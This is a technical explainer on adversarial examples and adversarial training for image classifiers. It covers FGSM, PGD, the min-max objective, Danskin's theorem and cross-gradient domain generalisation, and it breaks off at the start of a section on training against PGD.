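# Adversarial Training and Domain-Guided Perturbation of Training Inputs

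## Adversarial examples, loss gradients and domains

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a procedure changes each input slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the model has to learn the correct answer for the changed input. A related method, cross-gradient training or CrossGrad, changes inputs in the direction that most alters their apparent origin, such as the font of a printed letter or the voice behind a spoken word. It aims to make the model work on fonts and voices missing from its training data. Both methods find these directions by taking the derivative of a loss with respect to the input.

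### The loss and its two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a row of numbers as input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, the input has one number per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 1 for white. How the function turns pixels into a label depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large neural network has millions of weights or more.

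The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the unaltered training examples.

To find such weights, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples. The loss also depends on the input. Differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest.

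Take an image of only three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), and a classifier with the weights (2, −1, 0.5). It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Here the total is 0.3. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns that into a probability of 0.5744 for "positive", and if "positive" is correct the loss is −ln 0.5744, or 0.554. For this classifier the two gradients are easy to write down:

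- with respect to the weights: (−0.09, −0.21, −0.34), which is the image multiplied by −0.4256
- with respect to the pixels: (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21), which is the weights multiplied by −0.4256

A training step would therefore raise all three weights, the third one most. An attacker would instead leave the weights alone, darken the first and third pixels and brighten the middle one. Changing each pixel by 0.1 gives the image (0.1, 0.6, 0.7) and a total of −0.05, which flips the answer to "negative". Both gradients are more complicated in a deep network, but backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradient layer by layer, also computes the input gradient.

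### How large a change counts as small

The change in the example, (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), is a perturbation, and its size can be measured in more than one way. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.1. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.173. The perturbation (−0.17, 0, 0) changes only the first pixel and also flips the answer. Its ℓ2 norm is nearly the same, 0.17, but its ℓ∞ norm is also 0.17. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows only the first perturbation, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.18 allows both.

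The limit is written ε (epsilon). Together with a norm, it defines the perturbation set, which is all the changes the model must withstand. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this set as every δ whose norm is at most ε and for which x + δ is still a valid image, with all pixels between 0 and 1. A common choice is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

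In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than the precision of its data. An 8-bit image, for example, discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range. This argument does not apply to a limit of 8/255, and the case for that limit is simply that people still see the same object.

Limiting perturbations by a norm suits image data, but other domains have their own limits. In spam filtering, the natural limit is the number of words changed, because rewriting the whole message would remove the sales pitch. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, adds the example of malware, where the attacker can insert code that never runs but must keep the malicious code working.

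### What the attacker knows

Computing an input gradient requires the model's weights, which an attacker may not have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. This very strong assumption is mainly used in testing, to see how a model fares against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker is completely ignorant, since someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what pictures it was trained on.

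An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradient can use the gradient of a substitute model instead. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes this method for malware detectors. The attacker collects data similar to the target's, labels them with the target's outputs where these are available, trains the substitute on them, and then follows its gradient. The attack's success depends on whether an input that fools the substitute also fools the target.

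### The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, the group was studying which features a deep network relies on, not security, and so looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the label. The researchers expected to see changes to the objects or the background, but the images looked the same as before.

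Their search starts from an image x and a wrong label l of the researcher's choosing. Finding the smallest perturbation r for which the network answers l is hard to do directly, so they solved an easier problem, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates as:

minimise c·‖r‖₂² + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The squared ℓ2 norm keeps the perturbation r small. The loss is measured against the wrong label l, so it falls as the network's prediction moves toward l. The constant c sets the weight of the norm relative to the loss. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, and if c is too small, the image changes more than it needs to. For each value of c, a standard numerical routine called box-constrained L-BFGS improves r step by step, using recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. The box constraint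 keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. An outer search tries different values of c and keeps the closest image that gets the label l. With a neural network the result is approximate, because the search can settle in one of the loss surface's many local minima.

The method produced adversarial examples for every network tested. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, it produced altered photographs that the network all labelled "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified.

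More surprisingly, the examples transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and showed one network the digits they had altered to fool the other. At the original distortion of about 0.06, the network being tested got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% under random noise of similar size. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, it got 43% wrong, against 2.7% for noise. Because the two networks shared no training images, the perturbations could not merely exploit accidents of one training set. This transfer is also why attacks through a substitute model can work.

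The same paper contains the first attempt to train a deep network on such examples. The researchers kept a pool of them, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary MNIST training data. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using only weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% using carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images, with a separate pool for every layer. These error rates are for ordinary digits, so they show that the altered examples improve learning slightly, but they don't measure how well the trained network resists a new attack.

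Adversarial training with L-BFGS was also far too slow to take further. Every example needed its own search, with many gradient computations for each value of c, and because the weights kept changing, new examples had to replace those that had fooled the network early in training. Goodfellow and colleagues identified this repeated optimisation inside the training loop as the obstacle and introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces the search with a single step.

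These ideas predate their application to deep networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer edits messages with as little effort as possible and the filter is built to anticipate the edits. Training for the worst case has separate roots in robust optimisation, which *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) traces to the late 1990s. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to withstand the most harmful deletion of words from an email or pixels from an image of a digit.

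### Domains

An input can also be difficult when nobody has tampered with it. In *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*, which introduced CrossGrad, Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018) assembled pictures of 36 characters (the letters and the ten digits) in 109 fonts. Each picture's label is its character, and its domain is its font. It should be possible to change one without changing the other, since an A in a different font is still an A. The network was trained on about two thirds of the fonts and tested on fonts it had not been trained on.

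A domain is a source or condition that a group of data shares, such as a speaker, a hospital or a drawing style. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, as in *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026). By this definition, two hospitals are different domains if their scanners produce different images or if one hospital sees a disease more often than the other.

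Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on some domains so that it is accurate on others, without using any data from those target domains before the test. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes this from domain adaptation, in which the developer already has data from the target domain, typically without labels, and adjusts the model to them.

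Standard training tends to do poorly here because it optimises the weights only for the training domains. Shankar and colleagues explain that recognising a character is usually easier when one knows the font, so a network with enough capacity can in effect learn a separate rule for every font in the training set, and these rules may not fit a new font. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) points out that the unseen domain must share some underlying structure with the training domains for any method to work. For example, cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs can prepare a model for photographs of dogs because all of them show the same animal.

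### Two problems, two gradients

An attacker studies the model, directly or through a substitute, and searches the perturbation set for an input on which it fails. A new font also changes the inputs, but its designer does not choose the changes with the model in mind. Dalvi and colleagues made this distinction for spam. Methods for data that drift over time let the data change, but they do not let the changes depend on the classifier, as a spammer's do. Robustness to an attacker should therefore be measured on the worst input within ε of each test image, and robustness to a new font by accuracy on an ordinary sample of its characters.

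The changes also differ in size. Setting a letter in another font turns many pixels from black to white, a far larger change than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. A model could therefore withstand every attack within that limit on its training fonts and still misread letters in a new font.

The two remedies are nevertheless similar. Both compute a perturbation from an input gradient, add it to a training input, keep the original label and train on the result. Adversarial training follows the gradient of the label loss, so the model is more likely to misread the altered letter A. CrossGrad follows the gradient of a second network, a domain classifier that identifies the font, so the altered A looks less typical of its original font. Both methods assume that the altered picture is still an A. Adversarial training relies on ε being small enough to make this true. Domain-guided perturbation also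 requires, as Shankar and colleagues acknowledge, that the direction that changes the font is not largely the same as the direction that changes the letter.

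## Computing a perturbation from the loss gradient

The L-BFGS search looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead fixes a limit ε on the size of the change, then makes the allowed change that should raise the loss most. It finds this change from a single gradient by treating the loss near the original image as a linear function of the pixels.

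### The best single step

Write L(x) for the loss on image x, with the weights and the correct label held fixed, and g for the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The dot product g·δ multiplies each pixel's derivative by the change to that pixel and adds up the results. Since L(x) does not depend on δ, the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the limit allows. The δ that does this depends on the norm.

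Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel can move by up to ε whatever the others do. Its contribution is largest when it moves the full ε upward if its derivative is positive, and the full ε downward if its derivative is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε·sign(g),

where sign(g) has a 1 for each positive derivative, a −1 for each negative one and a 0 for each zero. This is the FGSM step. It raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative, because moving it takes nothing away from the others.

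Under an ℓ2 limit, the pixels share one budget. The dot product equals ‖g‖₂·‖δ‖₂·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when δ points the same way as g and has the full length ε:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂.

Each pixel now moves in proportion to its derivative, and the linearised loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) also gives the step for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. That step applies all of ε to the pixel with the largest derivative.

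The three-pixel classifier from the previous section had the input gradient (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21). With ε = 0.1, the FGSM step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the same perturbation that lowered the total by 0.35 and flipped the answer there. The best step of the same ℓ2 length, (−0.151, 0.076, −0.038), lowers the total by 0.397, but it moves the first pixel by more than the ℓ∞ limit allows.

The linear formula predicts that this FGSM step raises the loss by 0.149, and the true rise is 0.164. With ε = 0.01, the prediction is 0.01489 and the true rise is 0.01505, so making ε ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, in general, the loss after one such step differs from the highest loss within the limit by an amount of order ε². For this classifier, the step is exactly the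 worst perturbation in the set, because the total is linear in the pixels and only the conversion to a loss is nonlinear.

In a deep network, the step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can instead compute the loss for that label and subtract the signed step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the method in this form.

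### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from their argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Earlier accounts had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

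A 32 × 32 colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one input shifts the output by at most 0.000314, but if every change has the same sign as its weight, the shifts add up to about 0.96. If each input instead moves by +ε or −ε at random, most of the shifts cancel, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.000314 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned shift is about 55 times this standard deviation, which fits the earlier finding that random noise rarely makes a network misclassify an image.

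Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but designers often build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a perturbation designed for a linear model to work on deep networks too. They tested FGSM on models with no defence. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per class, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 images, rescaled so that ε = 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%.

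They also moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction and recorded the maxout network's score for each class. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This suggests that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. It may also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. A perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the second network's gradient, and networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights.

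Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument ignores the size of the output being shifted. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the ordinary output also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of shift to output stays constant. To show this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the test digits was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

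Their second counterexample is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. Following its gradient from a black image turns the right half grey and then white, and by then a person would change the label too.

The first objection depends on how the terms in the output add up. Enlarging a digit repeats the same strokes, so the terms reinforce one another as before. In a network with random weights, they mostly cancel, so the number of inputs matters. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied inputs of length √d, where d is the number of inputs. They proved that, with high probability, the output and the gradient both have a size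 of around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. One gradient step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output, and that step shrinks relative to the input as d grows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to networks with more layers. Training changes the weights, however, so these theorems show that the mechanism can work, but not that it accounts for trained networks.

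For trained networks, linearity is probably only part of the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) points out that some adversarial examples lie where the classifier is not locally linear, and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose another cause, the high dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For CIFAR-10, they measured about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, against roughly 20 for natural images of the class, so almost any image lies close to the set. Whichever explanation is right, FGSM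 only needs the loss to keep rising along the signed gradient as far as ε.

### Several small steps

Where the loss curves within the perturbation set, the gradient at the original image can give the wrong direction for some pixels. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with several smaller ones, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss and started it from a random point. With an ℓ∞ limit, it works as follows:

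1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
3. Project the image back into the perturbation set: return any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and clip again to the range from 0 to 1.
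4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

With an ℓ2 limit, step 2 adds α·g/‖g‖₂, and step 3 shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

Take an image of two pixels, (0.4, 0.7), with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06. Suppose that changing the pixels by a and b gives a loss of 1 + 4a − b + 20ab. The derivatives are 4 + 20b for the first pixel and −1 + 20a for the second. At the original image they are 4 and −1, so FGSM brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which gives the image (0.5, 0.6) and a loss of 1.3. Once the first pixel has risen by more than 0.05, however, the second derivative becomes positive, and the second pixel should go up as well. PGD can correct for this because it computes the gradient again after each step:

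| Stage | Image | Derivatives there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.42, 0.73) | 4.6 and −0.6 | 1.062 |
| After the first step | (0.48, 0.67) | 3.4 and 0.6 | 1.302 |
| Second step, before projection | (0.54, 0.73) | not needed | outside the set |
| Second step, after projection | (0.50, 0.73) | 4.6 and 1.0 | 1.430 |

The first step stays within the limit, so projection changes nothing. The second step moves the first pixel to 0.54, and projection returns it to 0.50. Two more steps reach (0.5, 0.8), where the loss is 1.5, its highest value in the set.

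The difference is large on real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and attacked it with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 95.2% on clean images and 32.7% under FGSM. Seven steps of PGD lowered it to 4.1%, and twenty steps to 3.5%.

### Restarting from 100,000 points

PGD climbs towards a nearby maximum of the loss, but a higher one may exist elsewhere in the perturbation set. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both standard and adversarially trained networks.

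The runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the set, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Yet for any one image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

If much higher maxima were easy to reach by following the gradient, some of the 100,000 runs should have found one. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do significantly better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. If one starting point in 10,000 led to such a maximum, 100,000 runs would almost certainly find it, but they would miss it about 90% of the time if only one in a million did. Such small fractions are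 plausible in high dimensions. For example, a region that covers 99% of the set's width along each of 3,072 input dimensions contains only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

An exact solver can check for such misses on small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represented the network and the perturbation limit as a system of linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for units that may switch on or off. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. They applied it to four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained with a provable bound on the worst-case loss:

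| ε | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD failed to find an adversarial example for about a tenth of the correctly classified images that had one at ε = 0.1, and for more than two fifths at ε = 0.4. In most of these failures, the nearest adversarial example was close to the perturbation limit. For a smaller network adversarially trained with PGD, the error rate at ε = 0.1 was 9.03% under PGD and 9.74% under the worst allowed perturbations. PGD is thus a strong attack, but accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

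### Choosing the settings

A value of ε is meaningful only with its pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255. An attack with ε = 8 on pixels from 0 to 1 could replace the whole image.

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far the attack can move an input. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, which can change a pixel by up to 0.4. That is enough to reach the limit of 0.3 from the pixel's original value, but not always enough to cross the allowed range from one edge to the other. On CIFAR-10, they used steps of 2/255, taking seven during training and twenty in their hardest test.

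Steps that are too small can make PGD weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for classifiers of cybersecurity data, using ten steps and five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased, but it surpassed FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.005 can change a feature by at most 0.05, whereas FGSM uses the full perturbation limit in a single step.

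Very large steps can overshoot a maximum of the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often reduced accuracy the most. They also found that the loss levels off after a few iterations at most step sizes, so running many iterations does not guarantee a strong attack.

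Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. With cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models. Two versions of Auto-PGD are part of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

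Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues measured an adversarially trained network's accuracy on MNIST at 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point and 90.4% after 40 steps from each of twenty. Comparisons between models may need fewer runs. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 networks almost identically with one restart and with five (rank correlation above 0.97). Its main tests use ten steps, with five restarts for each of the step sizes ε/4 and ε/10, and keep the most damaging result for each image. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) chose similar settings for small pictures of clothing, with 20 steps of ε/4 and three restarts.

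If ε is large enough to change the correct answer, no choice of steps or restarts can compensate. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people can still read the digits after changes of 0.25. Above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image a uniform grey, so Mądry and colleagues dismissed an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The limit also depends on the norm. Some MNIST digits with perturbations of ℓ2 length 4 could mislead a person too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) measures error using only perturbations that preserve the true label. This is possible because its mathematical model specifies the true label of every possible input. No such rule exists for photographs, so the choice of ε rests on human judgement.

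## Training on the perturbed examples

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on every batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. In the pseudocode below, θ stands for the weights, K for the number of attack steps and η for the learning rate.

```
start with random weights θ
for each epoch (one pass through the training images):
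    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ ← random perturbation within the limit ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
            δ ← project(δ + α·sign(g))
        θ ← θ − η·(gradient of the batch's average L(θ, x + δ, y)
                   with respect to θ)
```

The inner loop changes only the perturbations, and the last line changes only the weights. By the next epoch, the weights have changed and the attack starts from a new random point, so each image gets a different perturbation. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD without restarts during training and used restarts only in testing. Zhao and colleagues describe variants that instead start the attack from a perturbation saved from the previous batch or epoch.

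### The min-max objective and Danskin's theorem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of this loop as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the perturbation set. The inner maximisation looks for the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer minimisation looks for the weights that do best against those perturbations. If S contains only δ = 0, this is standard training. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, or 0.693, the network gives the correct label more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the limit can succeed on that image. PGD, however, finds only a lower bound on the maximum.

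Updating the weights requires the gradient of this maximum with respect to θ, but the worst perturbation itself depends on θ. By Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, the training procedure can ignore this dependence. It finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed and differentiates the loss as though the perturbed image were ordinary data. This works because no small allowed shift of δ away from a maximum raises the loss to first order, so the change in the worst δ when the weights change slightly adds nothing to the gradient.

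In an example with a single weight θ and a perturbation δ between −2 and 2, the loss is 2θδ − δ². The worst perturbation is δ = θ, which gives a maximum loss of θ². At θ = 1, the slope of θ² is 2. Holding δ fixed at 1 instead gives the loss 2θ − 1, whose slope is also 2.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The loss must be continuously differentiable in the weights, but ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, put kinks in it. Mądry and colleagues considered the kinks harmless because they have measure zero, so training should almost never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires an exact maximiser.

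PGD usually stops at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that this point is the worst one in some smaller region, so the update should at least lower the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found. A poor search can stall training even when the worst-case loss could still fall. If the loss is θδ, with θ = 1 and δ between −1 and 1, the maximum is at δ = 1, but a search that stopped at δ = 0 would produce a weight gradient of zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns of this kind of failure.

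The gradient is also only guaranteed to be correct if the maximiser is unique. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary without this condition, which said that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss as long as the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved it with a counterexample in which the step can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate. *Lecture 11* (Cevher, 2023) gives a simpler one. The maximum of θδ over δ from −1 to 1 is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update lowers θ below zero and |θ| increases. In their proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at the bottom of a kink it rises in both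 directions.

Separate perturbations often seem to have equal or nearly equal losses. Cevher reports this pattern in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, and it also appeared in the 100,000 restarts. Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed a method that computes several maximisers and uses them together to choose the update. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (rescaling a layer's values using the statistics of the current batch), and current theory does not explain why.

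The case for the weight update is therefore mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that the trained networks are robust, at least to the type of perturbation used in training.

A perturbation that exactly maximises cross-entropy loss may still be the wrong one to train on, because the highest loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Cevher gives the example of a dog picture with four possible classes. One perturbation gives "dog" a probability of 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, so the answer is wrong and the loss is 0.71. Another gives "dog" 0.26 and the other three classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the answer is still correct although the loss is higher, at 1.35. An alternative called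 BETA perturbs the input separately for each wrong class, raising that class's score relative to the correct one, and trains on the most successful result. With ten steps, its best accuracy under Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 was 44.3%, compared with 44.4% for PGD training, so the mismatch seems to make little difference to accuracy in practice.

### Goodfellow's mixed loss

The first practical version of adversarial training used FGSM and kept the clean images as well. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

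α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y),

where g is the input gradient. They used α = 0.5 in all their experiments, which was their first guess and worked well enough. Because FGSM needs only one gradient, they could compute new perturbations for the current weights at every update.

For logistic regression, a short calculation gives the exact effect of the adversarial term. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and write the loss as ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where b is a constant and ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The input gradient is a positive multiple of −y·w, so the FGSM step is −εy·sign(w). This step changes w·x by −εy‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The quantity y(w·x + b), called the margin, therefore falls by ε‖w‖₁, and the loss becomes

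ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

(The formula printed in the paper has y outside the whole bracket, which gives the penalty the wrong sign when y = −1.)

The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but adversarial training applies the penalty inside ζ. The three-pixel classifier from earlier has weights (2, −1, 0.5), so ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, and with ε = 0.1 the penalty reduces every margin by 0.35. For an image with a margin of 0.3, the loss rises from 0.554 to 0.718. For an image with a margin of 5, it rises only from 0.0067 to 0.0095. L1 weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 would add 0.35 to the loss in both cases. The adversarial penalty can therefore fade as the model becomes confident, while weight decay continues to push the weights towards zero. A model too simple to fit its training data never becomes that confident, and adversarial training makes its underfitting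 worse.

With more than two classes, weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do. The penalty assumes that the attacker can shift each class's score independently, but a single perturbation rarely lines up with the weights of every class. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference when they trained maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but with L1 weight decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but did not improve its test error.

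In their main MNIST experiment, adversarial training lowered the clean test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images out of 10,000. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. Five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the best earlier result of 0.79%. They used the error on perturbed validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones had levelled off while the adversarial error was still changing.

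The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. The error under FGSM with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network, while the original misclassified 40.9% of those made for the new one. When the new network misclassified an adversarial example, it still gave the wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%.

To test whether random noise of the same size would protect a network equally well, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more maxout networks on randomly perturbed images. One was trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and its error on FGSM examples was 86.2%. The other was trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and its error was 90.4%. Neither was much better than the undefended network. Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier calculation, and may even lower the loss, whereas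 FGSM finds hard cases that random sampling would almost always miss.

The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined, so the weight gradient of the mixed loss omits how the perturbation changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations, such as a scaled gradient or a small rotation, but these reduced error on clean examples less. Where Danskin's conditions hold, omitting this dependence does no harm.

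All these adversarial error rates were measured with FGSM, the same attack used in training. Networks trained with FGSM can learn to resist it and still fail completely against PGD.

### Training against PGD

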